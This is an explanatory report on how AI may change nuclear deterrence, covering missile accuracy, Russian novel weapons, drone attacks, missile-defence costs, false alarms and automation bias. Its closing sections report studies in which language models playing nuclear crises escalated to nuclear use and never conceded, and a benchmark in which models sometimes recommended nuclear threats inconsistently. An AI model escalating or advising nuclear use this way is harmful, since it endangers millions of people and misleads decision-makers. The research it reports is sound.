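A mobile launcher could still escape a glider or submarine missile by driving away while the weapon is in the air. An attacker could send the missile an updated location, but the United States has avoided this for nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal. AI on board might recognise the launcher without a signal. But ordinary ballistic warheads can't steer after the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch, so the attacker would need a new generation of missiles.

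### Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, or torpedo, that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred cite a Russian government document that gives Poseidon's purpose as creating "areas of wide radioactive contamination". Estimates of its yield range from 2 to 100 megatons. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor, which in theory gives it almost unlimited range.

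Russia designed both weapons to get around American missile defences. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2025) that Russia appears to see those defences as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

Russia began underwater trials of Poseidon in December 2018. An accident during Burevestnik's testing was widely reported, but both programmes continued. On 21 October 2025, Russia carried out what it called a successful first long-range flight of Burevestnik, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). President Putin said the missile flew more than 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* reports that Norway confirmed the launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Putin said Russia tested Poseidon a week later, according to TWZ's *Powered Test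 Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025).

Putin has since described both weapons as ready for deployment, but the Kyiv Independent reports that outsiders have verified little about their status. In May 2026, *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* (Aris, 2026) reported that Russia had just launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry Poseidon. The launch doesn't show that the submarine is on patrol with working weapons.

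Both weapons are too slow for a surprise attack. Burevestnik's claimed flight implies an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would need 60 hours to travel 6,000 kilometres. Poseidon also probably can't use satellite navigation deep underwater, and a workshop participant quoted by Aird and Aldred joked that one aimed at the American east coast would hit somewhere between Charleston, South Carolina, and Charlestown, Massachusetts, more than 1,000 kilometres apart. Former Russian officers have criticised Poseidon as noisy, slow and easy to intercept.

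These faults matter less for retaliation after a nuclear attack, but Russia already has missiles for that. Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of Russia's retaliatory weapons, because it threatens only coasts and a first strike would probably destroy most of the submarines that carry it. Both weapons would become more useful if American defences improved enough to stop Russia's ordinary missiles.

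Poseidon may be the first nuclear weapon that has to do anything complicated on its own after launch. That independence is dangerous because it may be impossible to recall a drone deep underwater if a crisis ends during its journey. ICBMs can't be recalled either, but they reach their targets in about half an hour, whereas Poseidon might travel for days.

### Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers

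On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several airbases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones, according to Ukrainian figures in Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). The drones had a short range, so Ukraine had to bring them close to the bases. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) reports that agents smuggled them into Russia over 18 months and that operators miles away flew them at parked aircraft.

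Ukraine said it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that some independent counts were between 10 and 20. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* estimates that the drones destroyed about 11 strategic bombers, based on officials' statements and images. Radar images that Janes examined show four destroyed Tu-95 bombers at one base.

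Russia had almost 60 Tu-22s, a similar number of Tu-95s and about a dozen Tu-160s before the attack, according to Forecast International's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Bomber Fleet in Elaborate Drone Plot* (2025). Losing 11 of these roughly 130 aircraft would shrink the fleet by about 8%, far below Ukraine's claim of 34%. Even on the lower estimate, Ukraine used only about 11 small drones for each bomber it destroyed.

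AI probably played a supporting role. TechUkraine's *Operation Pavutyna* (2025), an enthusiastic account from a Ukrainian technology organisation, says that developers trained the drones' software on old bombers in museums. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* infers from delays in one drone's video that it had to hover while its slow onboard computer worked out what to do. Software may have helped the drones find the weakest parts of each aircraft, but the attack succeeded mainly because Ukraine had secretly moved the drones within range.

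Parked bombers are unusually easy targets. They stand in the open at known airfields, where satellites can photograph them, and a small explosive can ruin a wing or ignite the fuel. Even the largest conventional bomb might not destroy a silo's heavy concrete structure without a direct hit. A submarine on patrol is underwater and hundreds of kilometres from anywhere a truck could launch drones.

The same kind of attack might work against other weapons that haven't left their bases. Evans and Schwalbe rate submarines in port as highly vulnerable. Mobile launchers in garrisons are also fairly fragile, though shelters or thick walls could protect them from small drones. Grey Dynamics lists exposed communications equipment as another suitable target, so a drone attack could interfere with retaliation without damaging any missiles.

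Russia did not respond to Ukraine's attack with nuclear weapons. It still had its silos and submarines, so it could retaliate if it needed to. Russia might have responded differently if the attack had hit all of its nuclear forces at once, or if it had thought the drones were the start of a nuclear strike.

### How much would change without AI?

Most of the improvement in missile accuracy since the 1980s came from better navigation and ordinary computing. Pimpale expects AI to improve accuracy further, because much of the remaining work is in signal processing and warhead software. That is plausible, though the new software would still need flight tests. But the first table shows that once warheads rarely miss, extra accuracy would destroy few additional silos. AI would probably affect nuclear missiles mainly by making smaller warheads practical.

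Hypersonic gliders, Russia's Poseidon torpedo and its Burevestnik cruise missile would exist without recent AI. Cheaper engineering could speed up later versions or let states buy more of them, but gliders would still be heavy and torpedoes would still be too slow to arrive within minutes. In their quick ratings of new technologies, Aird and Aldred put hypersonic weapons below more accurate warheads in importance, and both below better ways of finding nuclear forces.

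AI and robotics could change drone attacks much more. Drones that chose their own routes and targets would not need a radio link that the defender could jam, or an operator for each one. Automated factories could make far more of them. An attacker might then hit every exposed bomber, launcher garrison and radar in a country on the same morning, with drones that cost a small fraction as much as the weapons they destroyed.

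Defenders can cheaply counter this kind of attack by using shelters, nets and guards, and by moving aircraft around. They could put many of these defenses in place faster than an enemy could smuggle thousands of drones across a border. Protecting silos is harder, because stronger concrete no longer helps much against accurate nuclear warheads. A country can instead build more silos, leave some empty, or prepare to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive.

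## Could cheaper missile defences weaken nuclear retaliation?

A first strike doesn't have to destroy every enemy missile if the attacker can shoot down those that survive. No country can count on doing that today. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it, mostly to stop ICBMs, but the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that no system had proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack. A defence that would fail against 600 warheads might still stop 30, however, so cheaper interceptors would matter most after a first strike had destroyed most of the enemy's warheads.

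### Three chances to stop a missile

An ICBM's engines burn for the first three to five minutes after launch, called the boost phase. The bright exhaust makes the missile easier to detect, and one hit can stop all the warheads because they haven't separated yet. But the interceptor has to start from orbit or from near the launch site, which may be deep inside enemy territory. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, also warn that a warhead may survive the hit, fall short of its target and perhaps explode in another country.

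The warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives interceptors more time to reach them, and a few bases can cover a whole country. However, with no air to slow it down, a light decoy flies just like a heavy warhead. A defender that can't tell them apart has to fire at both.

In the last minute of flight, the warheads and decoys re-enter the atmosphere, where air resistance slows the light decoys more than the warheads. The defender can now tell them apart but has only seconds to hit the warheads, so it needs interceptors close to every city it wants to protect. The American Sprint missile, built to intercept warheads at this stage, reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. According to Pimpale, the Sprint site in North Dakota became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to stop funding it the same year.

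Large salvos favour the attacker at every stage, because each interceptor works only once. If an interceptor has a chance *p* of hitting a warhead, the chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits it is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each interceptor has a 55% chance of destroying a warhead, firing two at the same warhead raises the chance to about 80%, three to 91%, four to 96% and six to 99%. To get a 96% chance against each of 100 warheads, a defender would have to fire 400 interceptors, and about four warheads would still get through. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

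### The price of an interceptor and the price of a missile

Pimpale gives an example of the cost-exchange ratio. If a state can build another nuclear missile for $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10, and the defender loses the spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1, and it makes sense to build more interceptors.

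Real interceptors cost much more than this. In 2011 an American ground-based interceptor cost about $70 million, and each one sits in a silo that costs about $21 million. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of the interceptor to about $3 million. He doesn't expect silos to get much cheaper, because they need mostly manual labour and materials. He therefore suggests grouping interceptors in batteries.

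The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for one missile. A fuller version of the ratio is:

cost-exchange ratio = *n* × *k* × *I* / *M*

Here *n* is the number of interceptors fired at each object, *k* is the number of objects per missile that might be warheads, *I* is the price of an interceptor and *M* is the price of a missile. If a missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and the defender fires four interceptors at each of the ten objects, the 40 interceptors cost $4 million even at $100,000 apiece. The ratio is then 4 instead of 0.1.

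Telling warheads from decoys could therefore save a defender as much as cheaper interceptors would. Pimpale suggests doing this with lasers in orbit. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. This takes much less power than destroying a missile, and he thinks AI could speed up the development of both the lasers and the interceptors' software. The American Physical Society sees no prospect within 15 years of lasers that could destroy an ICBM during its boost phase.

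### Defence after a first strike

Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of a country's 600 warheads, roughly the number China has. 30 survive, and a defence that stops 90% of them lets three through. The result changes quickly with the quality of both the strike and the defence:

| Share of incoming warheads stopped | 30 survive: average number that get through | 30 survive: chance that none gets through | 60 survive: average number that get through | No first strike: average number that get through |
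|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% | 12 | 120 |
| 90% | 3 | 4% | 6 | 60 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Nobody knows how many warhead hits a leader would accept. Pimpale thinks much depends on whether an attacker would tolerate losing "a city or two", and he suspects that authoritarian governments and countries already at war would be more willing. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead could kill a million people in a major American city. Even if the defence stopped 99% of warheads, the attacker would still have a 26% chance of losing at least one city, and most leaders would probably refuse that risk in peacetime. A leader convinced that the enemy was about to launch all 600 warheads might strike first, because the 90% defence would let through 60 warheads if the enemy launched them all, compared with three after a first strike.

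The number of surviving warheads could also be well above or below the average. The 30 survivors might all be on one submarine that the attacker failed to find, and if it failed to find two, there would be 60. An attacker would therefore need a defence that could stop many more warheads than the average.

A first strike also shifts the spending race in the attacker's favour. If only one warhead in 20 survives the strike, the threatened state has to build 20 more to expect one more survivor. At $1 million each, those would cost $20 million, so even a $10 million interceptor would be cheaper. The attacker would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other 19, but combining a first strike with missile defence is much better for it than missile defence alone.

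### American defences in 2026

The only system built to protect the American homeland from ICBMs has 44 interceptors, with 40 in Alaska and four in California, according to Sankaran and Fetter. The interceptors hit warheads in space, and Pimpale puts each interceptor's chance of success at 55%. Against 30 surviving warheads, the United States could fire two interceptors at 14 of them and one at each of the other 16. About ten warheads would get through on average, even without decoys.

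President Trump's Golden Dome programme would add far more, including interceptors in orbit. These do not exist yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). In April the Space Force announced agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to develop them. It plans flight demonstrations in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). The Pentagon has also ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion, or about $49 million each (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*).

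The administration asked for $85.8 billion for missile defence in 2027, up from $68.3 billion the year before. That is about a fifth more than the $71.4 billion it requested for the Pentagon's nuclear weapons and delivery systems. The missile defence request includes a $17.9 billion Golden Dome fund, but Liang notes that nearly all of it depends on a separate budget bill. Congress had approved roughly $24 billion for the programme by May, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, had committed 90% of the available money by August, when he warned there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority. His deputy said in November that a stopgap federal budget had not slowed the programme, because the work was using money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing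 Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

Estimates of the full cost differ widely. Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that a system like the one in the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, $743 billion of that is for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the orbital interceptors.

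Guetlein replied that outside groups simply multiply the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The CBO priced its own illustrative design because the administration has not published one. Even at $1.2 trillion, the CBO would not expect that design to be "an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports.

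### What the Iran war used up

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows how quickly a country can run through its interceptors. Liang cites estimates that CSIS published on 21 April, less than eight weeks into the war:

| Interceptor | Stock before the war | Number used | Share used | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | 360 | 190–290 | 53–81% | 857 for $11.4 billion |
| SM-3 | 410 | 130–250 | 32–61% | 114 for $4.2 billion |

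Both interceptors mainly protect allies and bases against shorter-range missiles, so we can learn little from their use about how well the United States could stop ICBMs. The request does give some evidence about prices. It works out to about $13 million for each THAAD interceptor and $37 million for each SM-3. The previous year's budget bought 12 SM-3s of the same type for $445 million, also about $37 million each. The new request is for more than nine times as many at about the same price each, though manufacturers have had little time to expand. At that price, firing four SM-3s at a warhead costs nearly $150 million.

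Most of the replacements depend on the same uncertain budget bill as the Golden Dome fund. Until they arrive, an enemy with many cheap missiles could exhaust even a defence that performs well in each engagement.

### Where the figure of 1,600 interceptors comes from

Critics of orbital defences often say that stopping one North Korean missile would take about 1,600 interceptors, an estimate from the American Physical Society's 2025 study. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, uses this figure for the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel ICBM. An earlier study by the society, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) summarised, also found that stopping one solid-fuel missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors.

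So many satellites are needed because they circle the Earth, and at any moment almost all of them are too far from North Korea. The Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. The society assumes that sensors need 45 seconds to detect it and work out its course, which leaves about two minutes for an interceptor to reach it.

The figure of 1,600 interceptors is optimistic because it assumes that the decision to fire is instant and that every interceptor works, and it leaves Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. Allowing 30 seconds for the decision raises the number to 3,600. Ten missiles launched together would require 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 with those 30 seconds. Older liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, so 400 interceptors might be enough to stop one.

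Lair and colleagues use a simpler model, which comes to roughly this:

*N* = *s* × *A* / (π × (*vt* + *R*)²)

Here *N* is the number of interceptors in orbit, *s* is the number of missiles launched together, *A* is the area of the Earth that the satellites pass over, *v* is the interceptor's speed, *t* is the time it has to reach the missile, and *R* is the radius of the launch area. Halving the time roughly quadruples the number of satellites. For interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second after a 30-second delay, they get these results:

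| Missiles launched together | Burn time | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| 110 missiles from China's densest silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 245 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2 billion |

North Korea may not be able to build a missile that burns out in 100 seconds. Intercepting a Sarmat looks cheap because the model allows another 100 seconds for interception after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads could have escaped. The costs assume a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low. The model also ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, so it gives lower interceptor counts than the society's method. For one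 Hwasong-18, the count would be about 500 instead of 1,600.

A defence against North Korea would worry China because, in the model, the same 5,646 interceptors could also engage about 23 missiles launched together from the Chinese silo field. That wouldn't matter much while China had hundreds of missiles, but it might after an American first strike.

### Could AI make 100,000 interceptors affordable?

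Pimpale argues that the United States could put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for around $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs a tonne, that reusable rockets such as SpaceX's Starship cut launch costs to $100 per kilogram, and that AI and mass production cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. Launch and manufacture would then cost $10 billion each. His weight is cautious, since Lair and colleagues estimate 715 kilograms for a satellite with a 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor. The prices are much more doubtful:

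| Launch cost per kilogram | Price per interceptor | Total for 100,000 | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Pimpale) | $100,000 | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $857 (SpaceX's own cost for a Falcon 9) | $1.3 million | $216 billion | $43 billion |
| $4,200 (what SpaceX charges customers) | $1.3 million | $550 billion | $110 billion |

The last column is there because satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so about a fifth need replacing every year. Pimpale's $20 billion excludes these replacements, which would cost another $80 billion over 20 years at his prices. A superpower could still afford that.

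The Congressional Budget Office's estimate implies a far higher price. If each of its 7,800 places in orbit needs four satellites over 20 years, each satellite costs about $23 million to buy, compared with Pimpale's $200,000 including launch. A much larger order would lower that price, but even after a tenfold fall, 100,000 satellites would cost $230 billion. If hardware costs fell only two- or threefold by the mid-2030s, which is more plausible, the total would be between $800 billion and $1.2 trillion. Cheaper rockets alone wouldn't solve this, because the interceptors are the main expense, according to *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025).

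Even at Pimpale's prices, defence would cost more than offence against an intact arsenal. Each extra missile like the Hwasong-18 in a salvo would require another 1,600 to 3,600 satellites, costing $320 million to $720 million. The American Physical Society estimates that an ICBM costs about $20 million without its silo, so the cost-exchange ratio would be between 16 and 36. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the missiles, however, the other side would have to buy 20 missiles, for $400 million, to expect one more to survive, and the ratio would fall to between 0.8 and 1.8. Including the cost of silos would lower it further. Pimpale's argument therefore depends heavily on what share of the missiles the first strike destroys.

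His number of interceptors is more defensible than his price. He worries that a submarine could use up every interceptor in range by firing a salvo from one place. But he also estimates that submarines fire about one missile a minute, and according to the society, fresh satellites move into range about every 200 seconds, so the defence would face three or four missiles at a time. If those missiles burned for as long as the Hwasong-18, about 14,000 interceptors could cover them. That means 100,000 should be enough for one missed submarine within the latitudes that the satellites cover. Mobile launchers that fired together from the same region could be harder to stop.

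Pimpale allows three to five years to build the system and accepts that the time needed will depend on factories and launch rates rather than design work. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation so far, has about 10,500 satellites. To build 100,000 interceptors in four years, factories would have to produce nearly 70 a day. If construction took five years, the first satellites would be falling out of orbit as the last ones were launched. A rival would also see the constellation growing and could respond before it was ready.

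Some possible responses are cheap. A missile that burns out in 100 seconds instead of 190 would require about five times as many interceptors for the defender, and the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that it would need to be only 5% heavier. A state could also launch unarmed rockets to draw interceptors out of position, or shoot down satellites to open a gap in the defence. A 1990 study from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. Lair and colleagues note that a nuclear explosion in low orbit could also disable satellites over a wide area.

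Pimpale replies that after a first strike, the few surviving units would probably lack anti-satellite weapons and would struggle to coordinate. That is a good answer to tactics that have to be planned after the strike, but not to faster-burning missiles, which work the same way without coordination.

A state could also retaliate without long-range missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled into the attacker's country before the war. A first strike would probably destroy the bombers, but it wouldn't reach the smuggled bombs. Those could be discovered or stolen, so a government would probably try smuggling only if it no longer trusted its missiles.

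Pimpale's inverted ratio requires one side's costs to fall while the other's stay the same. If AI made everything ten times cheaper for both, a $1 million interceptor would face a $100,000 missile, and the ratio would again be 10. According to the essay, China's own AI industry should let it strengthen its forces in time, but Russia probably could not keep up. Russia has far more warheads than China, though, so more of them would survive an equally effective first strike.

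Orbital interceptors are therefore unlikely to block Russian or Chinese retaliation by the mid-2030s. Several hundred cheap ground-based interceptors are more realistic, and they could weaken retaliation from a badly damaged arsenal if engineers found a reliable way to tell warheads from decoys.

### Small and accidental attacks

Missile defence is more likely to stop a handful of missiles than a large attack. Costlow and Soofer (2023) argue for stronger homeland defences because North Korea's arsenal is growing and because Russia or China might fire a few missiles to frighten the United States into backing down. Golden Dome's first phase similarly focuses on defending against a limited attack by a rogue state and a strike meant to kill American leaders, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*.

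Missile defences could greatly reduce the harm from an accidental launch. If a single warhead would kill a million people, four interceptors, each with a 55% chance of stopping it, would reduce expected deaths to about 41,000. A president who expected to stop the missile would also have less reason to retaliate before finding out whether the launch was deliberate. These figures assume that the interceptors can find the warhead, but a Russian missile launched by accident might still release its decoys.

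From 1972 to 2002, a treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, only limited missile defences. A new limit could in principle allow protection against accidental launches without undermining any country's ability to retaliate, but the right number of interceptors would be hard to choose. With 90 interceptors of today's quality, the United States could fire three at each of 30 warheads and expect fewer than three to get through, if it could tell the warheads from decoys. That might look like a modest defence against North Korea, but China would have to consider how well it would work against the warheads China had left after an American first strike.

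## Would AI make a nuclear crisis harder to control?

Better sensors, weapons and defences change what leaders can do in a crisis. AI could also change what they believe is happening and how long they have to think. There is no public evidence that any nuclear state lets AI order a launch. The more immediate danger is that officials act on a mistaken AI assessment because they trust it too much or have no time to check it. But AI might also catch mistakes that people would miss.

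### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he decided it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. Other officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to act on the warning, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to causing a war.

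Some invented numbers show why he was right to doubt it. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, the satellites detect 99% of attacks, and they give a false alarm one night in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 9%:

0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance of a real attack falls to 0.2%. AI could do this calculation instantly. It could also compare the signal with the weather, the angle of the sun and every earlier false alarm, and might have recognised the reflection.

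However, the result depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If Soviet leaders had put the chance that night at 1 in 100, the same alarm would have been 17% likely to be real. The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. Its biased estimates contributed to another scare that year, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

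Modern AI would have a similar data problem, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. Developers would have to use simulations, missile tests and data from ordinary days. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A system trained on normal military activity might mistake a rival's defensive precautions for preparations for an attack.

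### Would the next officer doubt the machine?

People often accept a computer's advice even when they have better evidence against it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did flight tasks in a simulator with gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

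In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe a larger experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Neither experiment tested missile-warning crews, who train for false alarms and know what is at stake.

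Even if people trust AI too much, it could reduce the number of false alarms that leaders take seriously. For example, a warning system without AI might give ten false alarms a year, and its officers might wrongly accept 10% of them, or one a year. If officers accepted 65% of an AI system's false alarms, that system would do better only if it gave fewer than about 1.5 a year, a reduction of about 85%. A good system might manage that, but officers who saw a false alarm only every year or two would get less practice at doubting one.

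### Intelligence reports and a Chinese ship

Leaders in a crisis also rely on reports that analysts compile from many sources. AI can help analysts translate intercepted messages, sort images and find evidence that contradicts the main conclusion. But it can also introduce a false claim into an official report.

An AI error appears to have nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the US military, which claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it, but officials called off the operation after discovering that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false"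 and "almost started a war", according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the US command responsible for the region did not immediately comment.

Boarding the ship would have been a confrontation between two nuclear states over something that wasn't there, though it probably would not have led straight to a nuclear crisis. Officials had time to check the report because ships move slowly, but they would have had much less time if the chatbot had misidentified a missile.

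Accurate information can also make a crisis harder to control. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official thinks the other state may be preparing to attack, but a state that fears a first strike would also move its launchers to protect them. Slovic and Lin expect AI to deliver such warnings and interpretations faster than people can absorb them.

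### How the choice of options affects decisions

Military planners usually give a leader several options. AI could help them produce more options quickly, including limited or non-military ones they might have overlooked. It could also make a nuclear option look more reasonable.

Slovic and Lin report a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults that shows how much the list of options matters. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it over continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million.

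When participants later saw both nuclear options together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 people now looked like the moderate choice. The casualty figures were the same as before, so more accurate information would not have prevented the increase. Survey respondents may choose differently from a president with military advisers, but leaders also choose from lists of options.

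### Kenneth Payne's simulated crises

In 2024, researchers found that language models often escalated wargames between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another team found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. AI companies have since replaced those models several times, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

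Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are also no longer the newest models. In each game, two models played the leaders of opposing nuclear superpowers in a crisis. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

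| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so 7% is a single case.

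Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level, and only 18% of the time after the use of battlefield nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Some of this comes from the simulation's design. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis and occurred only after a game had reached the nuclear level. Some scenarios also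 included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that he could not completely separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story, because they were part of particular scenarios.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Models behaved much more cautiously when they had to recommend a single decision. In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. It varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. It asked every question five times with the answer choices in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

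In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, 1.9% of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. Repetition may explain some of it, because games in Payne's simulation lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 26% of 16-turn games, still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from playing to win against an opponent that is also escalating.

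Inconsistency is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could get a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asked the same question a minute later got diplomacy. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers wouldn't show that a model is cautious, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

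The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the differences may partly reflect real policies, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and suggested a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

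### What a model's play can show about states

Neither study predicts how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. A model playing a game doesn't risk losing real cities, and it doesn't have to persuade a cabinet, reassure allies or consider whether officers will obey. The benchmark includes no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether officials would do better.

The studies are more useful as evidence about the advice officials might get. The models made no concessions in Payne's games, which is a serious weakness in an adviser, because concessions helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Models may be able to suggest such a deal if the format allows it. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers to some arms control questions,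 the models did so 14 times out of 24 and proposed cooperation with conditions each time.

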